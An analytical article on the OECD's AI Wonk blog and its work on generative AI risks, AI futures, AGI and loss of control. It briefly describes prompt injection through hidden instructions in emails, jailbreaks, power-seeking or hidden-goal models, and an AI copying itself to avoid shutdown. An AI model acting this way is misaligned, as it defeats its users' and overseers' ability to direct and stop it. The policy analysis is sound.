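# The AI Wonk on generative AI, foundation models and advanced AI risk

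## What The AI Wonk is and how it first covered generative AI

The AI Wonk is an artificial intelligence (AI) policy blog published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with nearly forty member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. The blog appears on OECD.AI, the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, which also hosts a database of national AI policies, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and a monitor of AI incidents. Since late 2022, OECD staff and outside experts have used the blog to discuss the risks of generative AI and of the most capable models, and what governments might do about them.

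The OECD's main instrument on AI is the OECD AI Principles, a Recommendation that its members adopted in May 2019. Five principles concern AI systems and the people who build or run them: AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent and explainable, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. Five further recommendations to governments cover research, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and international co-operation. The OECD cannot regulate AI, and a Recommendation carries political weight but no legal force, so a government that neglects the Principles risks little more than embarrassment.

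### Who writes the posts, and with what authority

OECD staff write many of the posts, often in pairs or small teams, and guests from governments, universities, civil society and companies write others. Authors in the OECD's list of generative AI posts from the first half of 2026 include Karine Perset, who also worked on the OECD's early reports about language models, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, who has served as Costa Rica's science minister. A label at the top of a post shows what kind of organisation it comes from, and the OECD's own posts are labelled "Intergovernmental".

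Posts carry a standard disclaimer below the text that the opinions are "solely those of the authors" and should not be taken as the official position of the OECD or any member government. This applies to staff as well as guests, even when a headline mentions the OECD. A post that recommends a ban or a new safety test is therefore evidence that its authors favour the idea, not that any government does.

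Formal OECD reports go through more consultation and approval. OECD Secretariat staff prepared *AI language models* (2023) in consultation with government delegates to the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance. A second body of delegates, the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, approved the text in March 2023, a month before publication. Such approval means that member governments let a text go out under the OECD's name, but it doesn't commit them to act on it. It also doesn't make the report independent of the industry it describes. Of the 21 people named in the acknowledgements as taking part in expert interviews, 12 are listed under four language-technology companies, seven of them under the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The OECD also publishes working papers under its name, but these ordinarily present research in progress and invite comment.

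Expert groups also produce papers and meeting notes. The most relevant group here is the Expert Group on AI Futures, which advises the OECD on medium- and long-term risks and benefits. Its meeting notes record what invited specialists thought on a given day and are not binding, though OECD staff may later use the material in a report that goes to committee. A blog post is usually a short public companion to one of these longer texts. If the two differ, the longer text is the one to cite.

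### The basic terms

Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a prompt. The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) defines a foundation model as one that learns from large amounts of data and can then be adapted for a wide range of tasks. The two terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. One of the OECD's examples of a foundation model is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Developers used it mostly to classify and search text, and rarely to write it.

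"Advanced AI" and "frontier AI" mean the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human ability across a broad range of tasks. The OECD calls AGI a controversial concept and reports that some experts fear people could lose control of such a system, while others reply that focusing on AGI draws attention away from harms that don't depend on it.

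AI can do harm through misuse or misalignment. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write letters from a fake bank. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend, and it can occur even when nobody means harm. Checking who has access to a model may stop the fraudster, but it does little about a misaligned model used by well-meaning people.

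### The April 2023 post on language models

The blog published the OECD's *As language models and generative AI take the world by storm* less than five months after ChatGPT's release, in the same week that the report *AI language models* came out. Much of the post repeats the report's executive summary word for word. The post first describes a language model as a statistical predictor of the next word given the words before it, then discusses what could go wrong.

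The models are opaque, and several of the other problems follow from this. They are neural networks, large webs of numerical settings that training adjusts automatically, and even their developers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. According to the OECD, this makes their behaviour hard to predict and constrain. It proposed that researchers develop quality-control methods and standards suited to each use. The longer report added that governments could set minimum requirements in their own purchasing.

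The failure that most users have encountered is hallucination, in which a model states false things fluently and convincingly. The OECD connected this with accountability. It said that people tend to trust a machine's recommendations somewhat blindly, and that it may be unclear who is responsible when a decision turns out badly, especially because many products are built on another firm's model that the user has little insight into.

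Bias and privacy problems can both be traced to the training data, because a model can reproduce the stereotypes, personal details or copyrighted work in it. The OECD recommended more balanced datasets and audits before release. It also noted a drawback of the popular method of using one language model to search for bias in another, which is that the examining model's own biases may hide the problem. The report is weaker on model size. The OECD wrote that larger models suffer less from "certain types of bias", but this refers to omitted-variable bias, a statistical error that arises when a model leaves out a relevant factor and that has no direct bearing on whether a chatbot demeans women or minorities.

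The OECD was most alarmed about disinformation, which someone fabricates to deceive. It distinguished this from misinformation, which is false but not meant to harm. Language models make both easy to produce, and the post warned of deception tailored to the individual and spread at a scale that fact-checking, detection tools and media education could not readily handle. The supporting evidence was thin. The OECD cited two EU-funded projects, from 2018 and 2020, as examples of language technology helping with detection. One of them looked for the way false stories travel on social media, with far more "shares" than "likes". Both projects predate ChatGPT, as does the source for much of the report's risk chapter, a 2021 list of possible harms by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The chapter argues more from how models work than from counts of injuries or losses. That was reasonable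 in the spring of 2023, when few such counts existed and the OECD was building its incident monitor to supply them.

The passage that has aged best is about models that act. In the report, the OECD asked whether powerful language models should be able to send emails, make purchases and post on social media directly, "as opposed to their current use as passive question-answering systems", and suggested that guardrails might be necessary. In the post based on the report, the OECD replaced the sentence about guardrails with an argument that even a "passive" system affects the world, because it can change opinions, give bad medical advice or talk someone into doing something; political leaders and dictators also work mainly through language. The post therefore describes the risk more broadly but is vaguer about the remedy, and only the report's version went through committee.

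Later events have confirmed the premise of that worry. In March 2026 Sara Rendtorff-Smith and four co-authors wrote on the blog about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The post's summary in the OECD's listing describes agents built on language models as increasingly autonomous and able to interact with physical and virtual environments. Chatbots that only answered questions, as in 2023, had become one product among several. Among other subjects, a May 2026 post by Hector de Rivoire and colleagues covered prompt injection, a danger that comes with this change. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an incoming email, and the model carries them out. The damage is limited when a chatbot only answers questions, but it may not be when a model has access to the user's mailbox and bank card. In 2023 the OECD's discussion of security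 had centred on malicious code, scams and leaks of private data.

The dispute over training data has also continued, and a post of 31 March 2026 covers limits on web scraping, copyright and European privacy law. Venture capital investment in generative AI grew faster than the early figures implied. The OECD had cited an estimate that it rose from USD 230 million in 2020 to USD 1.37 billion in 2022. By the OECD's own count, it reached USD 17.8 billion in 2023, or 18.2% of all venture capital investment in AI. These figures are relevant to another worry in the April report, that the cost of computing power would leave the market to a few large companies, but they cannot show on their own how concentrated the market became.

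### The two reports of September 2023

In May 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima AI Process to work out a common approach to generative AI. They wanted a quick stocktaking, so Japan, which held the G7 presidency, sent members a questionnaire in June and asked the OECD to analyse the answers (上河辺, 2023, *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, a Japanese overview of international AI rule-making). The OECD's analysis, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), appeared on 7 September.

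上河辺 reports that every respondent named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion as a risk, and most named infringement of intellectual property and threats to privacy. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, listed risks in the same order when he testified to a parliamentary committee later that year. According to the testimony on openparliament.ca, he named disinformation, then copyright, then privacy, followed by exaggerated bias and discrimination. The benefits governments hoped for were higher productivity, more innovation, better healthcare and help with climate change.

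"Every respondent" means at most a handful, because the G7 has only seven member states, with the European Union as a further participant. The survey measured officials' concerns in the months after ChatGPT's release, not how often each harm occurs, and the OECD presents the results as a snapshot of the first half of 2023. Yet the report had more political effect than most OECD texts on AI. On the day it appeared, the G7 (2023) digital ministers endorsed it and promised a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The draft elements included safety measures before release, public reporting of a model's limits, and watermarks or other means of identifying AI-generated content. A scheme for companies to report on their own practices followed in February 2025, according to the OECD's database entry *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

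*Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence* (Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill, 2023), a working paper, appeared eleven days after the G7 report. It opened a new OECD series on AI and covered much of the same ground in more depth. Griffiths summarises its main findings for the law firm Burges Salmon in *OECD paper on initial policy considerations for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. People are becoming less able to tell AI-generated content from human work, and the harm could be worst on scientific questions such as vaccines and climate, and in polarised politics. Watermarks, detection software and models that cite their evidence would help, but the paper notes that such measures are "widely expected to be insufficient". Developers train models on copyrighted works, mostly without the owners' permission, and the law has yet to settle who, if anyone, owns the output.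 The paper is more hopeful about jobs than that year's headlines were. Highly skilled occupations are more exposed than in earlier waves of automation, but new tasks may create work in which people keep an advantage.

The paper also says that future risks could demand solutions on a "more systemic scale". The OECD's *Generative AI Issues*, an overview on OECD.AI, uses nearly the same phrase. It says that over the longer term, models might seek power or pursue hidden sub-goals at odds with human intent, which could lead to "collective disempowerment". It also warns that AI resources could become concentrated in a few multinational companies and governments. None of these risks were among the leading concerns Dufresne reported from the G7 survey. The OECD assigned them to its work on AI futures, which dealt mainly with misalignment and loss of control.

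### What the blog published in 2026

By 2026 the blog's generative AI page had changed in character. These are the ten latest posts in the OECD's listing, sorted by main concern, judging from their titles and one-line summaries.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | AI agents and their growing autonomy | Risk |
| 18 March | Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test AI under a regulator's eye | Governance |
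| 24 March | Public participation in AI governance | Governance |
| 31 March | Ethical sharing of training data | Governance |
| 14 April | Britain's transparency standard for algorithms in government | Governance |
| 19 May | AI in European healthcare, industry, transport and farming | Adoption |
| 21 May | Security of AI agents, prompt injection, model poisoning | Risk |
| 3 June | A toolkit that helps governments apply the AI Principles | Governance |
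| 5 June | AI in agriculture and food | Adoption |
| 30 June | Who uses chatbots, by country and demographic group | Adoption |

Of the ten posts under this tag, two are about risk, three about adoption and five about how AI is governed. Some could be classified differently. The post on training data deals with copyright and privacy and could count as risk, while the one on agents might be as much about capability as about danger. However they are classified, only a minority are about risk, and none of the ten summaries mentions disinformation, which every G7 respondent had named three years earlier. That does not mean the problem went away. Some of the blog's writing on risk is under the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* instead. Posts there from the summer of 2026 include Lee Tiedrich's five-step plan for better evaluation of AI systems and a piece by Iota Kaousar Nassr and Henrike Mueller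 on how financial supervisors can test AI in live markets.

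## How the Expert Group on AI Futures chose its ten main risks and benefits

The OECD began holding expert discussions about the future of AI in January 2022, according to its *AI Futures* page. Of these, a closed workshop on 20 October 2022, about six weeks before ChatGPT's release, did the most to anticipate the Expert Group's later concerns. Eleven outside experts and nine OECD staff attended. Four of the outside experts worked at AI companies: Jack Clark at Anthropic, Jade Leung at OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah at DeepMind. Most of the other outside experts came from organisations concerned with extreme risks, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

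Participants agreed that AI could produce critical risks, "including potential existential risks", and that these deserved governments' attention, according to the OECD's summary (2023). An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of civilisation. The experts thought that both narrow systems, built for one job, and more general systems could pose such dangers. Their examples included cyber weapons, mass manipulation and unreliable AI in chemical or nuclear plants. They wanted governments to act early because many of these risks grow steadily as systems become more capable and more widely used.

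The panel's conclusion was unsurprising given who took part. In a note under the list of participants, the OECD acknowledged that the workshop was an initial discussion among experts focused on long-term risks and promised broader input later.

### The founding of the group

The Expert Group was meant to provide that breadth. Its three co-chairs introduced it in *Announcing the new OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Futures*, an OECD post published on The AI Wonk on 12 July 2023, the day before the group first met. The co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, then head of strategic foresight at Germany's labour ministry. They wrote that expert opinion on AI's future ranged "from a golden age of humanity to an extinction-level risk".

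A table in the post listed six possible benefits and six risks. The benefits included better education, faster science and less tedious work. The risks were extreme concentrations of power, cyber weapons and AI in critical infrastructure, loss of control over superhuman intelligence, disinformation, a loss of human variety, and greater inequality. Inequality appeared in both columns because AI might reduce it or make it worse.

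The group started with 54 experts, about a third of them women, from at least 21 countries, as the OECD (2023) reported after the first meeting. Seven of the eleven outside experts from the 2022 workshop attended. So did people from Microsoft, Meta and Sony, and critics of the industry from the digital-rights organisation Access Now and the AI Now Institute. In its concept note, the OECD (2023) gave the group an informal advisory role and planned 90-minute meetings every six to eight weeks. The meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it, so readers of the published notes cannot tell whether a company employee or an industry critic made a given argument.

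### The survey

OECD staff compiled possible benefits, risks and policy responses from research and earlier discussions, and members commented on the draft list. From August 2023, the OECD sent members a survey of 131 items: 21 benefits, 43 risks and 67 policy responses. Members scored each item from 0 to 10 on importance and again on actionability, according to the OECD's (2024) notes on the September 2023 meeting.

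Members rated importance by how much governments should focus on the item, weighing both the size and the probability of its effects. An 8 meant it was among the most important issues for governments, and a 10 meant it was the most important. They rated actionability by how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve with the political will, ideally over the next 10 to 20 years. For a risk, a 10 meant those countries could almost certainly remove nearly all of it by themselves, while a 5 meant success might be partial, uncertain or unusually costly.

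Staff plotted the two scores against each other. Items that scored high on both became "policy opportunities", and important but difficult ones went under "heightened attention needed". Staff also calculated the variance of the scores to measure how far members disagreed, which an average can hide. An item averages 6 if every member gives it a 6, but also if half give it a 2 and half give it a 10.

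To build scenarios, the OECD took items that ranked in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability. It turned them into short descriptions of desirable and undesirable futures, and members explored which policies might lead towards the desirable ones. At the September meeting, members asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability did not mean low priority. But the filter excluded problems that seemed hard to act on, however important members thought they were.

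By June 2024 the list contained 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and a draft report reduced each category to ten. The OECD's notes on the September 2023 and June 2024 meetings do not include the number of members who answered the survey or the rule for the final cut. The draft kept nearly half of the benefits, but only about a quarter of the risks and 15% of the policy options. A place among the ten risks is therefore a better sign of members' priorities than a place among the ten benefits.

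### The ten risks and the ten policy actions

The OECD published the final report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, on 14 November 2024. Its blog post about the report, *AI's potential futures*, lists all ten benefits, risks and policy actions. The benefits range from scientific breakthroughs and better healthcare to more accountable public institutions. The OECD cited growth estimates ranging from a 1–7% rise in world GDP by 2033 to a tenfold rise over several decades if someone builds AGI. It called the higher estimate speculative.

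The table below groups the risks and matches each group with the most directly relevant actions. The OECD didn't pair the risks with the actions in its post.

| Source of harm | Risks | Closest policy actions |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI to do harm | Cyberattacks; manipulation and disinformation; invasive surveillance | Ban or restrict harmful uses |
| Systems that fail or behave in unwanted ways | Misaligned objectives; incidents in critical systems; opacity and weak accountability | Liability rules; disclosure; risk management; safety research |
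| Unequal shares of wealth and power | Concentration of power; greater inequality | Prevent excessive concentration; prepare workers; empower civil society |
| Competition and slow government | Races between developers; governments that cannot keep up | Joint safety standards to reduce racing |

The remaining action is to support particular benefits, for example with incentives for AI in healthcare or climate policy.

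Of the risks, only racing and concentration of power have actions of their own. Cyberattacks come first in the OECD's list of risks, but none of the ten actions is about defending computer systems, and a ban will do little to deter people who are already breaking the law. To help governments that cannot keep up, the OECD called in general terms for more foresight work and briefly mentioned regulatory capacity under concentration of power.

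The entry on misaligned objectives covers a wide range of harms. The OECD gives the example of software that screens job applicants and repeats past discrimination, but it also mentions "possible catastrophic consequences". This is the closest entry on the list to the 2023 table's warning about superhuman intelligence. A government could adopt the recommended risk-management rules with biased hiring software in mind and still be unprepared for a catastrophe.

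### Concentration of power from workshop to recommendation

Concentration of power is a good test of the process because the experts raised it at every stage. In 2022 their argument started with the cost of training large models, a concern the OECD also raised in its April 2023 report. They feared that the few big firms able to pay could make decisions without answering to anyone, and that governments would rush out policies after a model was in use.

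The co-chairs put "extreme concentrations of power" first in the risk column of their July 2023 table. Through the survey, harmful concentration then became part of the undesirable future scenarios, and controls against it became part of the desirable ones. Members largely agreed that governments should control dangerous models while also limiting concentrations of power. These aims can conflict, because strict controls on who may build or release a powerful model tend to favour companies that can afford to comply. Members had already disagreed about open-source models at the first meeting. Some valued them as a check on proprietary control, while others feared people would misuse them.

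In June 2024 some members asked for more work on the subject, according to the OECD's published notes (2024). They argued that whoever controls access to computing power has outsized influence over the technology's direction. They also worried about research moving from universities to companies, which one member linked to less creativity and a narrower focus on products.

Members also suggested a role for compute providers, the firms that rent out the data-centre capacity developers use to train and run models. Most regulations and voluntary commitments focus on developers and largely leave these firms out. A member asked whether compute providers could step in when warning signs appeared in AI development or use, and one expert compared them to a bank that suspends an account when a card payment looks fraudulent.

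The analogy with banks is attractive but incomplete, because a bank can see who is being paid and how much, while a compute provider may know little about what its customer does with the machines. Some of the largest providers, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, also develop AI models, so asking them to police the industry would give more power to some of the firms that members were worried about.

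By November 2024 the OECD was describing the risk in more political terms. It said that a few companies in a small number of countries dominate AI research and development, and that some experts fear these companies could turn market control into political power, possibly leading to mass surveillance or authoritarian rule. The matching action calls for fair competition, stronger regulators, digital public goods and international co-operation. Most of this does little about the cause the experts identified in 2022. Competition law can stop a dominant company from abusing its position, but it doesn't make a large training run cheaper. Public funding for computing power might, and open-weight models could spread access to the results.

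The OECD also wants governments to reduce races between developers. That may be easier when there are few developers, so progress on this action could hinder the action on concentration. The blog post contains no advice for governments that have to choose between the two.

### The dispute over AGI

In its July 2023 concept note, the OECD claimed a "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for the possibility of AGI and reduce its risks well in advance. But members' comments at the first meeting reflected wider disagreements over the potential for AGI, its possible effects, and how much attention it deserved compared with the harms of narrower systems.

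The argument returned in June 2024, when several members wanted the group to look harder at AGI. Some proposed a dedicated workstream to study how to align such systems with human preferences and keep them under human control. They pointed out that some experts and industry leaders expected AGI by 2027 or sooner, and asked how governments could prepare for it. They also argued that, regardless of the forecasts, governments needed help to understand the debate because AI companies had made AGI their stated mission and the press was covering it.

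Other members thought the subject already received too much attention, both from people predicting doom and from people predicting utopia. One said that people may have overestimated generative AI when it first appeared, that narrower systems could still cause tremendous problems, and that big technology companies often promote talk of AGI to raise money. Another wanted the group to start with the evidence for each risk and prioritize the risks with the best empirical support and the largest effects. Members also disagreed about whether AGI was a coherent concept.

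The need to attract investors is a reason to distrust company forecasts, but a company can exaggerate and still build what it promises. Later progress has also made the suggestion of early overestimation less plausible. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems scored barely better than chance on a test of PhD-level science questions in 2023 and have since beaten human experts on it.

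The call to begin with evidence is harder to answer, because it keeps governments from spending money on whatever story is most frightening. But nobody can have incident data on systems that don't exist yet, so applying this rule strictly would always rank AGI below present harms, however likely or dangerous it was. Members who wanted a workstream were asking governments to prepare before such data existed. As a compromise, one member suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities advance dramatically while old problems such as hallucination remain.

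### How far the ranking can be trusted

The OECD asked every member the same questions, recorded disagreement and took comments on the drafts, all of which strengthened its method. But the co-chairs and OECD staff selected the members, and staff drew up the first list of items. The co-chairs said they had sought people with different positions on current debates, which helps but doesn't make the group a representative sample of experts or of the public. Some members thought the early results were also biased towards ideas people already knew, which might explain why some items on AI safety scored so highly and why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits.

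The importance score also combined likelihood and severity, which a government needs to know separately. Suppose one risk has a 1% chance of killing a million people and another has a 50% chance of killing 20,000. Each has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, so a member could reasonably give both the same score. But a government would probably want emergency plans for the first and immediate prevention for the second. The OECD numbered the ten risks in the blog post but gave no scores with them, so a reader can't tell whether the first risk is far ahead of the tenth or level with it.

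A larger survey has since provided probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a study by the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 international experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, so the experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their ratings after seeing how the others responded. Dangerous capabilities and competition, which are also on the OECD's list, were among the five harms they rated most severe.

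For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continued. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives more than a million deaths or losses of more than USD 100 billion as examples of catastrophic harm. A financial crash could cause losses that large without killing anyone, so the estimates do not mean that each of these risks has at least a 10% chance of causing more than a million deaths.

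The estimates are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they were all different routes to the same disaster, that chance could be as low as 10%. The risks surely overlap, since competition between developers can lead to the release of dangerous systems, but the separate percentages don't show by how much.

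According to a forum post about the study, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the experts also estimated each probability assuming that governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. This is more useful than the OECD's actionability score, because the difference between the two estimates shows how much the experts think those efforts would reduce the risk. The study is also relevant to concentration of power. The experts assigned most responsibility to AI developers and to governments and other governance bodies, but considered users and the public the most vulnerable. On the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers argue that this mismatch weakens the incentive to act.

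None of this makes the percentages accurate. Experts have no track record in forecasting AI catastrophes, and 272 people can share the same mistake.

### The missing forecasts and the turn to scenarios

The OECD had planned to test its own experts in this way. In June 2024 Rafał Kierzenkowski, its senior counsellor for strategic foresight, told the group about an exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind. Members would estimate the probability of the benefits and risks they had identified, and the OECD would compare their answers with those of "superforecasters", who have a strong forecasting record but need not know much about AI. Members were to receive invitations in July. The OECD does not appear to have published any results, and its notes on the group's meetings in November 2024 and March 2025 do not mention the exercise.

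The group turned to scenarios instead. According to the OECD (2025), members agreed in November 2024 that they could contribute most there, and planned to study how AI's capabilities might develop and affect particular sectors. They also discussed how to publish their disagreements, and one expert suggested showing the distribution of members' answers rather than seeking a consensus.

At the March 2025 meeting, Schönstein proposed four scenarios ranging from a plateau to transformative advance (OECD, 2025). The target year was 2035, but members thought this might be too distant and asked for earlier dates such as 2027 and 2030. Some also wanted the scenarios to cover politics, economics and how centralised the leading models would be. Others argued that so many variables would make the scenarios impossible to compare. A suggested compromise was to start with technical capabilities and leave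 the wider context, including access to the systems, for later. The group also began work on AI agents and planned smaller sub-groups and another survey of members.

The capability scenarios appeared in February 2026 in the working paper by Hobbs and colleagues, who were OECD staff and thanked the Expert Group for its comments. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the paper, had attended the 2022 workshop as an adviser at Longview Philanthropy. In the four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. AGI and superintelligence, which had divided the group in 2024, appear as variants of the fastest scenario, so the group's work now included them without a separate workstream.

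Hobbs and colleagues judged all four scenarios plausible but declined to assign probabilities because the uncertainty was too great. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions, and precise figures might well have suggested knowledge that nobody had. But a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on preparing for the fastest scenario has to judge how likely it is. Without probabilities from the paper, officials may treat all four scenarios as equally likely.

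The paper uses information up to October 2025, and AI has already surpassed its slowest scenario, in which progress stalls and AI systems in 2030 can do a range of tasks that take people hours. By December 2026, the leading systems were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

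## Posts on loss of control, red lines and AI agents

Loss of control occurs when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The AI Wonk published a post about it by Wim Naudé and Otto Barten, *Artificial General Intelligence: can we avoid the ultimate existential threat?*, on 26 January 2023. This was eight weeks after ChatGPT's release and almost six months before the Expert Group on AI Futures first met.

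Naudé works on the economics of AI and is a visiting professor at RWTH Aachen University, according to the OECD.AI profile *Wim Naudé*. The profile also lists a 2021 article subtitled "Neither Utopian nor Apocalyptic Impacts Soon". According to the profile *Otto Barten*, Barten is a sustainable energy engineer who founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam after deciding that existential risks mattered even more than climate change. Fleming (2024) describes the Observatory in *Ban Advanced Future AI Before It Is Too Late* as a think tank dedicated to stopping advanced AI from ever emerging.

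### The case for precaution

Naudé and Barten argue that an AI at least as intelligent as a person could redesign itself, and that the improved version could do the same. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would produce an AI far more intelligent than people, who would then be unlikely to control it. The AI might wipe out humanity or trap it in a permanent dystopia, more likely by accident than on purpose.

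Naudé and Barten saw "no solution in sight" to the problem of giving such a system the right goals, which makes these risks more worrying. Writing human values directly into the system looks hazardous. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Stuart Russell, later a co-chair of the Expert Group, has suggested leaving an AI uncertain about its goals so that it has to learn from people and defer to them. Others want an "AI Nanny", a superhuman AI that would stop AGI from arising too soon, but it would raise the same problem because it would also need the right goals. Naudé and Barten mention more than 50 such proposals and quote a verdict that nobody has any idea how to carry them out.

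A self-improving system might develop so fast that it gives no warning and leaves no chance to reach the off switch. Naudé and Barten therefore favour a form of the precautionary principle, under which nobody develops AGI unless its safety is proven. This might work while only large, rich teams can try. But if computing power keeps getting cheaper, small groups could try too, and regulators could hardly watch them all. The only option left might be to regulate hardware worldwide. Because a treaty could take as long as those on nuclear weapons or the climate, Naudé and Barten want governments to start at once.

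### Weak steps in the argument

Naudé and Barten report that some experts think AGI is far off or impossible because nobody understands the brain and consciousness well enough. They reply that inventors often build things before they understand them, and give aeroplane wings as an example. The general point is true, but wings are a poor example because engineers can calculate a wing's lift very accurately, and the remaining arguments are mostly about how to explain lift simply.

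They concede that innovation usually proceeds in fits and starts, so people may have time to remove fatal flaws. This second doubt does more damage than the first because it undercuts the claim that there will be no warning. AI has improved through a long series of public releases, and many people have raised the alarm. A sudden jump could still come later, but so far the difficulty has been agreeing on what to do about the warnings.

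The claim about self-improvement has held up better, though Naudé and Barten stated it too strongly when they wrote that human-level AI "will" be able to improve itself recursively. Building a new model also requires chips, data and experiments that take time to run, so intelligence alone isn't enough. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research, so recursive self-improvement had begun, but with people still involved.

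The post's only probability is from the philosopher Toby Ord, who, Naudé and Barten wrote, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next hundred years at one in ten. This slightly misstates the estimate. Kattan explains in *Extinction risks and resilience* that Ord's figures are for threats to humanity's potential, which include a permanent dystopia in which most people survive. Kattan also warns that putting numbers on the subject doesn't imply any reliable statistical analysis. Researchers can at least estimate the risk from asteroids and volcanoes using how long humans and their ancestors have survived, but there is no such record for AGI, so Ord's figure is his considered judgement.

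Many AI researchers share Ord's level of concern. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cites a survey of nearly 3,000 researchers who had published machine-learning papers, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The argument doesn't really depend on Ord's number. With eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means an expected eight million deaths, which would justify a good deal of precaution. But the argument does depend on a reason to think that precaution would work without giving up too much, and here Naudé and Barten waver between two rules. One forbids AGI until it is proven safe. The other, near the end of the post, is to weigh risks against gains for each technology. Suppose an AGI could cure most cancers and had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The first rule would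 forbid it, since even a tiny risk means it hasn't been proven safe, while the second would probably allow it.

Drastic measures can be dangerous too. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) include those dangers among the problems that existential risk researchers need to handle better, and judge the field's approaches "not yet fit for purpose". That judgement also weakens Naudé and Barten's appeal to the field's consistent finding that human inventions carry a high risk of extinction, because researchers who share a faulty method can all reach the same wrong answer.

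Naudé and Barten want hardware regulation because cheap computing could put AGI within reach of small teams. But governments can control chips most easily while the best ones are scarce and expensive, and by the time a small team can build AGI on ordinary machines, those machines will be everywhere. Chip controls would therefore restrain large developers far better than the small teams Naudé and Barten had in mind.

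A ban on AGI would also need a test for AGI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) cite Naudé and Barten's post as an example of public worry about existential risk. They found that definitions of AGI differ widely. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine can go into an average American home and make coffee. An AI might pass the first test but fail the second because it has no hands, and a regulator would have to decide whether the ban applied.

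*Are AI existential risks real*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on risks more urgent than existential ones, but accepts that safety measures will become necessary as AI approaches human intelligence. This advice is sensible if human-level AI is decades away, but it is much harder to defend at the end of 2026, when the leading systems are solving famous open problems in mathematics.

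### Superhuman intelligence and résumé screening

The OECD post of July 2023 referred to "Inability to control superhuman intelligence". The OECD post on the Expert Group's 2024 report referred instead to "misaligned objectives", with biased résumé screening as the example. Russell, Francesca Rossi and Michael Schönstein signed both posts, according to the OECD.AI profile *Stuart Russell*, so a change of authors cannot explain the new wording. The wording may have changed because they described all ten risks in the later post as "present today", which nobody could have said of superhuman intelligence.

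Misalignment can cause loss of control, but either can occur without the other. A hiring program that has learned to reject women is misaligned, but the personnel department can still switch it off. The department loses control when switching the program off no longer works, for instance because it has copied itself to other computers. People can also lose control of a system that does exactly what they asked. For example, a hospital may be unable to turn off its scheduling software if it has dismissed its schedulers and thrown away the old procedures.

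### Prohibited uses and prohibited behaviours

In the 2024 post, Russell, Rossi and Schönstein also recommended banning "red line" applications, such as those that severely infringe human rights. These red lines limit what people do with AI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the blog in September 2025, also includes red lines for what AI systems do themselves. It is campaign writing, labelled "Civil society", and ends with an invitation to join the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

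The authors define red lines as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on uses and behaviours that are too dangerous or unethical to permit. A prohibition on use applies to people, so a city may own software that can track everyone through its streets, but the law forbids using it that way. Prohibited behaviours must be ruled out in the system's design. For example, a household AI agent must refuse to track the neighbours even if its owner orders it to or tries a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the safeguards.

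Most of the examples of prohibited uses, such as autonomous weapons, social scoring and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, are familiar from other debates. The prohibited behaviours are more relevant to loss of control, because a ban on harmful uses doesn't cover an AI doing something harmful that no user requested.

Some of the behavioural lines are less absolute than they sound. The authors want AI systems to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, but then say that an "unauthorised user" must never get detailed assistance. This implies that some users would be authorised, perhaps in defence laboratories, and that someone would have to check who was asking. They also want AI never to claim to be a real person, but that rule would need an exception for people using a chatbot to rehearse a play.

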